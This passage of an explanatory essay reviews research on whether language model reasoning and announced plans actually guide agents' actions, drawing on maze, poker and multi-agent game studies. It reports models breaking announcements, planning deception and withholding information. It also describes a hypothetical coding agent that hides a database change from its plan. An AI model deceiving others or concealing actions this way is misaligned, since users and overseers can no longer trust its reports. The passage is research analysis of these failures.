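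Mendi and Bent also tested whether the text affected the decision. Cutting the trace in half changed 27.7 per cent of decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. Without any reasoning, this model spoke up almost every time, so any disruption of its usual format made it more likely to speak. Half of the real reasoning preserved more of the original decisions than filler did, and this difference of 12.6 percentage points is a better measure of the content's effect than the 27.7 per cent alone. The effect is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance.

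They then tried to strengthen the effect by training. The reward for a correct decision was higher if completing the trace led to a different decision from cutting it short:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3 \cdot dep)$$

Here $dep$ is 1 if the decisions differed and 0 if they didn't. The training didn't make decisions depend more on the content of the reasoning. A model can get this reward even if its decisions depend only on whether there is text in the usual place.

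### How a closing statement can record a choice that the text shaped

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* tracks in more detail how a model's choice develops during its reasoning. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per move and forced it to choose a direction. The average probability of the move it eventually made was 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace, not much above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four directions, and 0.92 over the last quarter.

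Half of the choices had settled by 49 per cent of the way through the trace. The model clearly stated its choice, as in "so I should go right", in 753 decisions. In all but one of them, its preference had settled before the statement, typically 523 tokens, or several paragraphs, earlier.

The earlier text may still have produced the choice. Someone who adds up a long bill on paper knows the total before she writes it at the bottom, but she would have got a different total if she had miscopied a figure halfway down. In the maze, only 37 per cent of choices had settled before the trace first mentioned a direction as a possible move. In the rest, the model had already started discussing its options in writing by the time the choice settled.

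In the first of two tests of the text's effect, the researchers combined the description of one situation with the beginning of a trace from another, where the model had made a different move. They did this 396 times with passages from early, middle and late in the trace, each time forcing the model to choose a move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the situation described. Telling the model to disregard the borrowed reasoning made little difference. Part of the effect, though still caused by the text, may come from false information about the maze, because much of the early part of a trace describes the surroundings.

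In a second, smaller and more precise test, the researchers interrupted a trace and added a sentence in which the model appeared to recheck the maze and find that its second choice was correct. The effect depended on how much probability the model was already giving to the move it would eventually make.

| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
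| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move only 9.6 per cent of the time, but one sentence that was not neutral could usually change the model's choice, even when the model was almost certain. The preference had seemed settled only because nothing later in the original trace disturbed it.

These figures probably overstate how easily text would redirect the model in normal use. The model had to choose immediately after the inserted sentence, so it could not look at the maze again and reject the sentence, as Khanzadeh's agents often did with false first steps. The sentence also named the answer outright, whereas ordinary reasoning usually influences a choice less directly.

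Edits to the model's internal activity had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern. Replacing all activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with activity from another trace produced the intended move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. Text can affect a model only through its activity, so these results don't show that the text matters more. The researchers may have edited the wrong places, and Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with a similar method on other models.

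The reasons for a change of preference are harder to establish, but discovering an error about the maze evidently isn't the usual one. The researchers asked the model six questions about its surroundings throughout 46 decisions, and compared its answers before and after 682 changes of preference. At least one answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 cases, though most answers were right from the start, so there were few errors to correct.

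Settling early isn't always a fault, because more reasoning doesn't reliably improve a choice that is already good. Of those 682 changes, 182 replaced a poor move with one of the best available, and 161 did the opposite. In a plan for a larger job, though, stopping too early can hurt the result, as with the coding agents that settled on a patch before diagnosing the bug.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models, but with a sharper transition, often within a single step. The steps after the transition left the probability of the answer unchanged. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the later steps had no effect on the answer, but it doesn't show the same for the earlier steps.

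### Putting the explanation after the action

The order of writing can settle part of the question by design. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied models that drive cars or control robots from camera images. In the usual arrangement, the model writes its reasoning $R$ and then chooses its action $A$ with the reasoning in view. If $X$ stands for the image and the instructions, the probability of that reasoning and that action together is

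$$\Pr(R \mid X)\,\Pr(A \mid R, X)$$

When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an incorrect version and kept the image the same, a score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. The reasoning had a large effect on the decision.

Lin and colleagues then reversed the order, so that the model chose an action and explained it afterwards:

$$\Pr(A \mid X)\,\Pr(R \mid A, X)$$

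In this setup the model acts before it explains, so the explanation can't have influenced the action, though it could still be accurate. Acting first also gave better driving and robot control than reasoning first, at least for more capable models. Lin and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because they also trained the models differently.

A coding agent's plan can rationalize one choice and help produce another, if the agent writes it after choosing a repair but before deciding whether to run the tests.

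### From the reasons to the stated decision

An agent can act on its stated decision even if the decision doesn't follow from its reasons. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes a gap between what models know and what they do. It uses a language model to judge whether a player's reasoning supported the action it took. A mismatch could arise because the player drew the wrong conclusion from its reasoning, or because it drew the right one and then did something else.

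*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared models' actions with both their stated decisions and their reasoning. Models played Texas Hold'em against each other, and some had to state their decision on a separate line before acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted that line in 0.7 per cent of decisions and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4 per cent. When Wang used a simple program to search Haiku's reasoning for phrases like "should raise", the apparent rate of contradiction was 26.4 per cent. Most of those contradictions were errors by the program, which tended to pick out options the model had mentioned and rejected.

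The models' decisions followed less reliably from their reasons. In a separate test, the models had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand as a share of the pot, and a rule for comparing the two. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42 per cent and the price at 16.7 per cent. The rule it had just written required a raise whenever the chance exceeded the price by more than 5 percentage points, but it called, explaining that its hand was marginal.

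Errors of this kind made up a third of Haiku's wrong decisions that Wang could classify. Of these errors, 99.5 per cent were too cautious, whereas a weakness at comparing numbers should have produced errors in both directions. When Haiku was told to apply the rule mechanically, such errors fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of all decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely made them, so the problem isn't common to all models.

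Haiku's rule was therefore not its real reason for calling, or was only part of it. But the remark about marginal strength may have accurately described what outweighed the rule. A trace can contain both a reason that had no effect and one that did, so it may be too simple to call the whole trace faithful or unfaithful.

The close match between stated decision and action is also weaker evidence than it seems that the plan constrains the action. The model wrote both in the same reply, with little in between. Both could have come from a choice it had already made, in which case changing the stated decision might not have changed the action. Even if the model follows a decision it has just stated, it may not follow one it stated twenty tool calls earlier.

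### What single choices leave untested

All the faithfulness experiments described so far concern one choice or answer at a time. The models decided whether to call a tool, whether to speak, what to bet or what to answer. The driving models could produce a short path as their action, but the reasoning that Lin and colleagues altered applied to the current decision. The maze takes many moves, but the model received no record of its earlier moves or reasoning, so it couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next.

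The studies of coding agents by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues and by Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested plans over many steps. But Liu's group changed plans that came from outside the agent, and Oota's group compared whole runs with and without a plan the model had written. Neither group changed a line of the agent's own plan partway through a job to see what happened several steps later. That experiment would directly test whether an agent's actions depend on its stated plan.

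Results for single choices may overstate or understate how much a plan influences an agent's later actions. The sentence in the maze came immediately before the model's choice, whereas a line in a plan may be thousands of tokens back. But the maze model had its whole situation in context at every step. An agent that no longer has the user's reasons in context may rely much more on what it wrote earlier.

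### Confabulation in people

People also give sincere but wrong explanations of their own choices, which psychologists call confabulation. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right by a wide margin. They said they chose it for its quality, and when the researchers asked whether its position could have influenced them, almost all said no.

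In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most of them didn't notice the exchange, a failure the researchers called *choice blindness*. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong face, such as liking a woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

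The steered models resemble these people. An outside influence determines what the model does or what the person seems to have done, and the explanation is fluent but mistaken. However, the people in the photograph experiment explained a choice they thought they had already made, while the steered model wrote its explanation before it acted, so the explanation could have contributed to the action. A false explanation also doesn't rule out a real decision. The shoppers were wrong about why they had picked a pair of stockings, but nobody infers that they hadn't really decided on it or that they would have put it back.

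### When a rationalization begins to guide conduct

An explanation can be wrong about why someone started an action but accurately describe what they do next. Michael Gazzaniga studied patients after surgeons had separated their brain hemispheres to treat epilepsy. In one case, the researchers showed the word "walk" only to the patient's right hemisphere, which couldn't speak. The patient stood up. When they asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. That answer came from his left hemisphere, which hadn't seen the word.

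The patient did not stand up to get a Coke, but on David Velleman's account of agency, saying so gives him a motive to get one. Velleman holds that people want their own behaviour to make sense to them, so they tend to do what they have said they are doing. In his essay *The Self as Narrator*, he argues that a person fits the story of her life to what she does and also fits what she does to the story. If the patient then walks to the fridge and takes out a Coke, his statement accurately predicted what he did next, even though it was wrong about why he stood up.

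In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that rationalization might be useful because people often act from instinct, habit or custom, which can contain useful information they have never put into words. When someone rationalizes, she works out what beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, and then adopts them. These may not have caused the action, but they let her use the information in later reasoning. For example, a cook who has always let meat rest before carving it, because her mother did, may decide that this keeps it juicy and then do the same with a dish her mother never made.

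The argument depends on the original action having been sensible. A bad habit can produce a bad reason, which people then apply to cases the habit would never have reached. Experimental evidence suggests that invented reasons can have lasting effects. In a study published in 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political survey and then showed them the altered answers. People who accepted an altered answer moved towards it, and some of the change remained a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who were also asked to argue for the view.

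A language model agent could end up in the same position without any desire to make sense to itself. Suppose training has given a coding agent a habit of making small patches. It makes one, and explains in its plan, without evidence, that the project's maintainers prefer minimal changes. Ten steps later, it finds that a proper repair would mean rewriting a function. The invented preference is now in its context alongside what it knows about the project, and may lead it to reject the rewrite. The rationalization now filters the agent's options, as Bratman thought an intention should, but in this case it makes the agent's work worse.

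The maze experiment makes this sequence more credible, since a single unsupported sentence redirected most choices there. But coding agents ignore much of what they plan, so an invented reason may have no further effect. Researchers could test this by combining two of the methods above. They could steer an agent towards an unusual repair, let it write a plan that justifies the repair, and then remove the steering before the work starts. In half of the runs, they would also delete the plan. If the agent carried on with the repair only when it could still read the plan, then the plan would have started as a rationalization and later guided the agent's actions.

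## Plans announced to other agents as cheap talk

When an agent announces a plan, other agents can act on it too. Suppose two coding agents share a project and one writes to the other, "I will rewrite the parser, so leave that file to me." The message is cheap talk because it binds nobody and doesn't itself change either agent's payoffs. The other agent should still usually believe it, since both would lose work if they edited the same file at once.

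### How a costless message can carry information

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the standard theory of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends a message before the receiver acts. For example, a builder knows how long a job will take, and his client sets the deadline. The true length of the job, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The client wants the deadline to be $\theta$, and the builder wants it slightly later, at $\theta + b$. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual deadline and the one they want.

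If the client believed exact figures, the builder would add $b$ to every figure, so she can't take them at face value. She can still believe something vaguer. Suppose the builder says only "short" or "long", and the client sets the deadline in the middle of the range that each word covers. The words are credible if a builder whose job falls exactly on the boundary $x$ doesn't care which of them he uses:

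$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1 + x}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With $b = 0.1$, the boundary is 0.3 and the deadlines are 0.15 and 0.65. A builder with a job of length 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two deadlines. With a shorter job he prefers to say "short", and with a longer one he prefers to say "long", so he tells the truth. If $b$ is 0.25 or more, no such boundary exists, and the client learns nothing from what he says.

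However, truthful talk is never guaranteed. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Every cheap talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. If the client ignores the builder, he may as well say anything, and if he does, she is right to ignore him. In some games this is the only kind of equilibrium, for example when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

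Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk will generally bring people to an efficient outcome and the view that nobody should ever believe cheap talk. They complain that economists are inconsistent, sometimes assuming the first and sometimes the second. A message can be true even if sending it has no direct effect on payoffs, and a listener can have good reason to believe it. In the builder's case, that reason is the interests he and his client share.

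### Self-committing and self-signalling announcements

An agent that announces a plan is describing its own future action, which it can still change. According to *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007), Joseph Farrell proposed that listeners should believe such an announcement if it is *self-committing*, meaning that the speaker does best by doing what he said if the listener believes him and responds in her own best interest. The speaker then has an incentive to keep his word, but despite the name, the announcement does not bind him.

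Robert Aumann thought this wasn't enough to guarantee coordination, and that the announcement also had to be *self-signalling*, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. His example is a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the hunter who chooses the row.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
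|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose one hunter says, "I will hunt stag." If the other believes him, her best reply is to hunt stag too, because she gets 9 from stag and only 8 from hare. His best reply is then also to hunt stag, so the announcement is self-committing. But if he has already decided to hunt hare, he gets 8 if she hunts stag and 7 if she doesn't, so he still wants her to believe that he will hunt stag. He would say the same thing whatever he planned to do, so the announcement is not self-signalling, and on Aumann's view she learns nothing from it.

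She also has a lot to lose by trusting him. If $p$ is the chance that he hunts stag, she gets $9p$ from hunting stag and $8p + 7(1 - p)$ from hunting hare, so she should hunt stag only if $p$ is more than $7/8$. A small change in the payoffs would make his announcement informative. Suppose a hunter who hunted hare got 6 instead of 8 when the other hunted stag. If he had settled on hare, he would then prefer that she hunt hare too, since 7 is more than 6, and he would have no reason to say that he was hunting stag.

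Part of the disagreement is about when the speaker decides. Aumann's objection assumes that the hunter has made up his mind before he speaks. If he speaks first and decides afterwards, he can reason that the other hunter probably believed him, so hunting stag is now his best choice too. A coding agent could be in either position, because it may decide what to do before or after it writes its plan.

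An agent that says it will write the parser is easier to believe than the hunters. It wants the other agent to stay away from the file only if it plans to rewrite it, since otherwise the parser may never get written. Its message is therefore self-signalling as well as self-committing. An agent that needs a user's approval is more like Aumann's hunter, because it wants the user to believe it will run the tests whether or not it will.

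Announcements can also fail Farrell's weaker test. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives a diner 10 worth of pleasure and costs 8, while a cheap dish gives 5 and costs 2. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to the diner's pleasure but only $6/5 = 1.2$ to her share of the bill, so she gains 3.8 whatever the others order. If everyone therefore orders it, each nets 2 instead of the 3 they would each net if all ordered the cheap dish. "I will order the cheap dish" is not self-committing, because the speaker would gain by breaking it even if everyone believed her.

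Games like this are the most useful for testing whether an announcement controls an agent. An agent that keeps a self-committing announcement may only be following its interests, just as a coding agent that runs the tests may only be following a habit. A diner who says "cheap" and then orders the cheap dish, however, gives up 3.8 by doing so, which is some evidence that her announcement affected her choice.

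### Announcements that the experimenters assigned

Two studies from 2026 put language models into the same six games.

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | As above |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay at home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, otherwise −5; 0 for staying |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; 1 for not volunteering if someone else does, otherwise −5 |
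| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The catch, or 0 for everyone if the total is over three per person |
| Public Goods | Give 0 to 5 tokens | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the tokens given |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice one's own |

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, each as the only model in groups of three to five members. The prompt gave the model the rules, a line beginning "You publicly announced", and the other members' announcements, then asked for its actual move. The researchers tested every possible combination of announcements five times and used the most common answer for each. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, ranging from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

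Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves to give every model the same cases, so the models did not break promises they had chosen to make. The researchers argue that models which depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own as well. That is far from certain, because people mostly announce what they are already inclined to do and so keep many announcements without effort. An assigned announcement will often be one the speaker would never have made.

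The figure of 56.6 per cent is also hard to interpret without a baseline for a model that ignores its announcement. Because each possible announcement appeared equally often, such a model would depart from its own half the time in a game with two options and five times in six in a game with six. Averaged over the six games, that is 66.7 per cent, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's score. The assigned announcement seems to have made no difference to that model.

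The announcement did make a difference for other models. In the Public Goods game, Qwen3-30B always gave the number of tokens stated in its assigned announcement, so its choice depended entirely on that line. In the El Farol game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its announcement in all 14 cases with groups of three or four. A model that ignored the announcement would have departed from it in about seven, so the announcement apparently pushed Claude toward the opposite choice. Claude may have counted its own announced visit as part of the crowd and stayed home to avoid the crowd, though nobody tested this explanation. The departure rate alone doesn't show whether a model disregards its announcement or reacts against it.

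Some of the departures also benefited everyone. In one case, the model had announced a catch of two fish and the two other fishers had announced four each, for a total of ten, which would have emptied the lake and left everyone with nothing. Catching one fish instead of two would save the lake, but the study would count it as a lie. The models departed from their announced plans 72.9 per cent of the time when doing so could benefit them without hurting the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when it could benefit them only at the group's expense.

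Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the explanations for all 20,428 departures. About half didn't mention the announcement, and another third mentioned it only in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". About 5 per cent used words like "lie" or "break promise". Most of the rest gave strategic reasons, such as that nobody would see the move. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximising their payoffs without reflection, and that deliberate deception was less common.

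However, silence is weak evidence of this. The prompt asked for the model's "actual action and brief reasoning", and a model that answered in that order wrote its explanation too late to affect the move. The models also had little reason to discuss a promise they had never made. At least one of the recorded lies looks like a slip. Qwen3-30B had supposedly announced that it would catch no fish. In its explanation, it argued for keeping to this and concluded that zero was the best choice, but its recorded catch was five.

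### A private plan and a public announcement

In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan, which included the move it intended to make and what it would say. The agents announced their moves one after another, and then each chose its actual move. After seeing the results, they rated how much they trusted one another, and these ratings went into the prompt for the next round.

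Let $a^{\text{plan}}$, $a^{\text{pub}}$ and $a^{\text{act}}$ be the move that an agent planned, announced and made. An agent breaks its announcement when $a^{\text{act}} \neq a^{\text{pub}}$. The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that were already at odds with the plan:

$$PR = \frac{\#\,(a^{\text{act}} \neq a^{\text{pub}} \text{ and } a^{\text{pub}} \neq a^{\text{plan}})}{\#\,(a^{\text{act}} \neq a^{\text{pub}})}$$

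The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model, with the premeditation rate in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
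| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0.0% | 25.0% (75%) |

Each model's honesty varies widely. GPT-5.2 ranges from 15 to 97 per cent, Claude from 0 to 62 and Llama from 10 to 99. Where agents broke nearly all their announcements, they had nearly always planned to break them.

Claude's perfect record in the Weakest Link fits the theory. An announcement of full effort is self-committing there, because if everyone else makes an effort of 5, an agent gets 5 by matching them and only 4 by dropping to 4. An agent that plans to slack also gains nothing by persuading the others to work harder, since its own low effort sets the reward. The other two models had the same incentives and still broke many of their announcements, so the payoffs don't determine how honest a model is.

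In the three games with two options, an agent's move must match either its plan or its announcement when the two contradict each other. The shares Shi and colleagues report therefore show how often each model did what it had planned and how often it did what it had announced.

| Game | Model | Did what it planned | Did what it announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 99.9% | 3.3% |
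| Diner's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5% | 73.3% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| El Farol Bar | GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| El Farol Bar | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 63.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Llama 4 Maverick | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4% | 38.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 90.5% | 34.3% |

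In eight of the nine rows, the private plan predicted the agent's move better than the announcement did. This looks like the difference between an intention and cheap talk. The agent had written both the plan and the announcement, and both were in its prompt when it chose its move. Where they conflicted, it usually followed the plan. The location of the text can't explain this, as it might when a coding agent overlooks a line thousands of tokens back.

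The exception is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. It did what it had announced in 71 per cent of cases but what it had planned in only 54 per cent, and of the announcements it broke, it had planned to break fewer than one in twenty. The best move in that game depends on what the others do. If an agent plans to volunteer and then hears two others offer, it gains by leaving the job to them. It may then have good reason to reconsider, and Bratman thinks intentions should give way to relevant new information.

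An agent that departs from its intended move may not have changed its plan. The prompt for the private plan also asked how the agent would react to what the others announced. If an agent wrote that it would volunteer unless someone else offered to, and someone did, it was following its plan when it stood aside. The study compares only the intended move with the actual one, so it would count this agent as deviating on impulse. Agents could have followed their plans exactly in some of the apparent failures in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the El Farol game.

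The near-perfect figures for the Diner's Dilemma have the opposite weakness. Since the expensive dish always gives a higher payoff, an agent that planned to order it would probably have done so without a plan, and nothing it heard from the others gave it a reason to change. Llama's agents, by contrast, planned to order the cheap dish, announced the expensive one, and then ordered the cheap one, which earned them nearly 3 each. They kept to their plans although ordering the expensive dish would have earned an agent 3.8 more. Their announcements make little strategic sense, because an agent that orders the cheap dish benefits when the others do too and has no obvious reason to tell them that it won't.

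These results therefore support control in several conditions, but they don't establish dependence. Shi and colleagues caution that the private plan is also model-generated text and may not reflect the process behind the choice, and they describe their rates as self-reported premeditation. The plan could be an early sign of a preference that would have produced the same move anyway, and the same doubt applies to reasoning traces. The prompt's wording may also have encouraged the split between plan and message. The researchers asked the agent separately what it would do and what it would say, told it to maximise its outcome, and later asked for its "ACTUAL" action.

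Researchers could modify the experiment by replacing an agent's private plan, just before the final choice, with one that the same model wrote in another run, while leaving the announcements unchanged. They could then change the agent's own announcement and keep its original plan. If the agent's moves followed the substituted plan but not the substituted announcement, the plan, unlike the announcement, would be guiding its choice as an intention does.

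### Announcements that change to fit the action

Several models broke fewer of their announcements as the rounds went on. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent in the first round and 5 per cent in the last, while Claude's rate fell from 100 to 8 per cent. Llama's rate in the Weakest Link fell from 72 to 10 per cent.

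This did not happen in other conditions. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent of its announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, and Llama at least 95 per cent in the El Farol game. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the share of announcements GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10 per cent in the first round to 33 per cent in the last. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to rely on the others to volunteer.

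The payoffs show that the improvement came from agents changing their announcements to fit what they were going to do anyway. Claude's agents earned almost exactly 2 each in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, which is what they get if everyone orders the expensive dish, so their orders had barely changed. GPT-5.2's agents did much the same in the Public Goods game. The average payoff there is 5 plus half the average gift, so the payoff of 5.03 in the last round implies that they were giving almost nothing, and they mostly said so in their announcements.

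These agents mostly revised their announcements to match their behavior, as one would correct a mistaken prediction, rather than acting on what they had announced, as one would carry out an intention. Their later announcements were therefore more useful to listeners, but this gives no sign that announcing a move made an agent more likely to make it. The Claude agents in the Public Goods game are a partial exception because their behavior changed along with their announcements, from giving nothing in the first round to giving about two tokens each in the last.

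The value of an announcement also depends on who hears it. When one Llama agent dined with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned 0.02 per round on average, and they earned 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues think Llama treats announcements as commitments and acts on them, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat them as cheap talk.

This is a real risk for anyone who combines agents from different companies, but other figures in the study make the explanation doubtful. Two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 4.38, against 1.53 for the GPT-5.2 agents. When a single Llama agent announced first among Claude agents, their orders matched its announcement 80 per cent of the time, while its orders matched their announcements only 55 per cent of the time. If Llama were the trusting one, its orders should have matched more often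 than theirs. But orders can match by coincidence, so these figures don't show whom the Claude agents trusted either.

### Agents that can stay silent

Every agent in these games had to announce something, so an agent that meant to order the expensive dish could lie about it or admit it, but couldn't stay silent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered resources in a simulated settlement and sent messages as they pleased, and their prompts didn't mention deception or strategy.

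Even among agents whose goals were fully aligned, 28.65 per cent of messages were deceptive. The rate among competing agents was lower, at 21.65 per cent. Competing agents also talked less and hoarded what they found, so the difference between the two groups was much larger per opportunity to deceive than per message. Planned deception was about four times as common as impulsive deception among competing agents, but only about a quarter as common as impulsive deception among aligned ones. In 61 to 93 per cent of the rounds with planned deception, the agents withheld information and sent no deceptive messages.

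The three-stage design of *When Agents Lie* may partly explain its premeditation rates. An agent that has to speak, and has just written down what it will do and what it will say, can conceal its move only by lying. The later study also changed the model, the game and the prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to silence alone. It does show that counting false announcements can miss most of the planned deception.

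The same gap exists outside games. A coding agent that expects its user to object to a change in the database settings can leave the change out of its plan and make it anyway, without ever promising to leave the settings alone. Every sentence in the plan might be true, and the agent might complete every listed step. To notice the problem, someone would have to look for actions missing from the plan, as well as for planned steps the agent skipped.

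### Whether an agent's own message steadies it

Messages might keep agents on a course of action even when the messages don't predict that course. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of games with two possible moves. The study used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four games and six cover stories, such as a business rivalry or a friendship. In half of the pairs, each agent sent the other one short sentence before every round. The researchers measured how often an agent switched moves from one round to the next. Averaged over all conditions, switching fell from 63.8 per cent without messages to 18.9 per cent with them.

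The starting figure is strange. If an agent chose A with a fixed probability $p$ each time, independently of what it had done before, it would switch with probability

$$2p(1-p) \leq \frac{1}{2}$$

It could never switch in more than half of the rounds. The models exceeded that because two of them, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, mostly alternated between A and B every round, even in games where one move was always better. With messages, their switching fell by 83 and 74 percentage points. Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 alternated less to begin with, and their switching fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 points. Most of the average effect therefore comes from messages interrupting the alternation in Qwen and Granite. Messages significantly increased switching in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and cover story, all with stories about friends or colleagues.

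The prompt told agents not to reveal their choice of action, so their messages weren't announced plans either. Agents could express goodwill or ambition but not say "I will play A". An agent that kept choosing A after such a message was consistent, but it wasn't following a plan it had announced.

To find out which text mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from the games with messages. They kept the earlier history fixed, changed only the text that came immediately before the move, and read off the probability $p_t$ that the model would choose A in round $t$. The chance of a switch between one round and the next is then

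$$E_t = p_t(1 - p_{t+1}) + (1 - p_t)\,p_{t+1}$$

The table shows how many percentage points each text took off the expected switching, compared with showing no text. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Text before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Agent's own message | 4.73 | 1.59 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Own words, labelled as the partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
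| Partner's words, labelled as the agent's own | 4.38 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −2.10 |
| Unrelated text | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |

In Qwen and Falcon, an agent's own message steadied it about a third as much as its partner's message did, and less than unrelated remarks such as "The sky is blue". In Gemma and Granite, the agent's own message had almost no effect. These results count against the idea that sending a message commits an agent psychologically, because its own message should then have steadied it most. The label mattered more than who wrote the message. Qwen's own words steadied it by 13 points when the prompt attributed them to the partner, and by less than 5 when it attributed them to Qwen.

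The replay tests only the latest message, while the games also contain earlier messages and the moves that followed them. Granite's switching fell by 74 points over whole games, but its partner's latest message did not reduce switching in the replay, so the improvement probably built up over several rounds. Once two agents have chosen A a few times, that record may lead them to keep choosing it. The replayed decisions also came from games in which switching was already low, so any text had less room to reduce it. A message that named a move might also bind an agent more than a vague expression of goodwill.

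A further experiment suggests that the effect of a partner's stated intention on the models depended on the partner's last move. Lorè and colleagues gave each model one of two standard messages, in which the partner said that it intended either to seek a mutually beneficial outcome or to put its own score first, along with a record showing that the partner had last played A or B. When the partner had played A, Gemma's expected switching was 12 points higher with the selfish message than with the cooperative one. When the partner had played B, it was 24 points lower. Granite showed the same reversal, with expected switching 20 points higher after A and 13 points lower after B.

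## Whether telling someone a plan creates an obligation

A message that economists would call cheap talk can still create an obligation. If a neighbour says she will feed your cat while you are away and then forgets, she faces no penalty, but you have a complaint against her that you wouldn't have against a stranger. Your complaint doesn't depend on how determined she was when she said it. If an agent doesn't follow its stated plan, its user may have a similar complaint against the agent or a company behind it.

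### Three versions of one sentence

Suppose the coding agent had written one of these sentences to its user:

- "I don't expect to touch the database settings."
- "I'm planning to leave the database settings alone."
- "I promise to leave the database settings alone."

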